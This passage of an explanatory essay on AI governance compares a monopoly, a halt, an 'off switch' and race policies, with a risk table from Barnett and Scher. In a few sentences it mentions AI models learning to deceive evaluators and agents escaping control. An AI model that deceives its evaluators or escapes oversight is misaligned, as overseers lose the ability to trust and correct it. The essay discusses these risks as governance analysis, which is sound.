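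An international monopoly would instead end the race by leaving only one developer. Emery-Xu and colleagues trace the idea to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, which proposed putting all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Inspectors would only have to make sure that nobody outside the monopoly had enough advanced chips to build a transformative system, rather than judge what each country was doing with its chips.

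A limit on everybody's development could be less stable than a monopoly in one respect. It might keep many competitors close to the forbidden level, where any of them could cheat, while a monopoly could move so far ahead that nobody else could realistically catch up. But a monopoly would still have the problems of any single developer, including the danger that somebody captures it. To reduce that danger, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest building its data centres where the major powers could easily destroy them.

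Barnett and Scher compare four scenarios by how much risk they see in each:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project to reach superintelligence first | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
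| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. The ratings also seem to describe a halt that succeeds, since the table of risks has no column for the chance that governments try to agree on one and fail. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of implementing a halt separately, as a drawback.

An "off switch" is easier to defend than an immediate halt. It means preparing the laws, institutions and monitoring that would let governments stop dangerous projects if they later decided to. Governments that disagree about the danger today could still agree to build it. But governments could also abuse it, so Barnett and Scher want several countries to control it.

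Immediate restraint has some political support too. In November, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If only the United States paused, her proposal would resolve the rivalry between American companies but not the rivalry with China.

### Policies that help under every diagnosis

A government that does not know which game it is in can look for policies that are useful in all of them. Independent evaluation with access to a developer's internal systems is a good candidate. In a stag hunt, evaluators can reassure rivals. In a prisoner's dilemma, they can detect cheating so that someone can punish it. They can also give a court or regulator evidence of harm to outsiders, and help developers find faults that even the most careful would miss. Evaluators become less useful if models learn to deceive them, so governments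 should also pay for research on better tests.

Reporting incidents quickly is useful for similar reasons. Other developers can use a report of an escaped agent to learn what to repair, and a government can use several reports to revise its estimate of the danger. But companies may hide incidents if reporting them brings only lawsuits and bad publicity. A law could reduce this by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself.

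Barnett and Scher mark some research questions as relevant to all four of their scenarios, including how much computing power the most advanced models will need, how to respond to an AI emergency, and how to keep algorithms secret. Research on computing needs would help regulators decide which developers to watch and treaty negotiators decide where to set a limit. Emergency plans would be useful whether an AI escaped because its developers rushed or because of a fault nobody could have foreseen.

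Protecting models from theft keeps them away from criminals and preserves a careful developer's lead, but it also makes it harder for rivals to see what that developer is doing. If states deter each other by threatening sabotage, very good security could even provoke an attack. Governments should therefore combine stronger security with some way for outsiders to check what a laboratory is doing.

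Spending more to win the race does not pass this test. It may help a state in a prisoner's dilemma if its rival is sure to race. In a stag hunt, it can destroy the trust both sides need to cooperate. If the main problem is intrinsic to the technology, spending more leaves less time to solve it.

### Whether one remedy can replace the other

The earlier tables on separate and joint remedies showed that ending rivalry and solving the control problem can each, once achieved, make the other less necessary. While people are still working on them, though, each remedy depends on the other.

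Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research raises the level of capability that a developer can handle safely. If evaluators find that the developer is about to exceed that level, it has to stop. A developer under too much competitive pressure to stop gains little from the evaluation. Much of today's safety research consists of evaluation, so competition reduces the value of even excellent research.

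A race also leaves researchers less time to study each generation of models. Finding a technical solution may therefore require some coordination, even if that solution would then make coordination unnecessary.

Coordination also depends on technical work. Governments cannot set a sensible limit without some idea of where the danger begins, or enforce it without reliable monitoring. They also need research to persuade a rival who thinks the danger is small.

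Supporters of racing can fairly reply to part of this argument that slowing development may also slow safety research, because safety researchers need capable models to study and to use as assistants. This is more plausible given the agents that outperformed human researchers on known alignment failures. But the reply bears more on when to pause than on whether to pause. If developers stopped when their models were useful for research but not yet able to escape control, researchers could keep using those models for years. Developers would have to recognise that level when they reached it, and each would need to know that the others had stopped there too.
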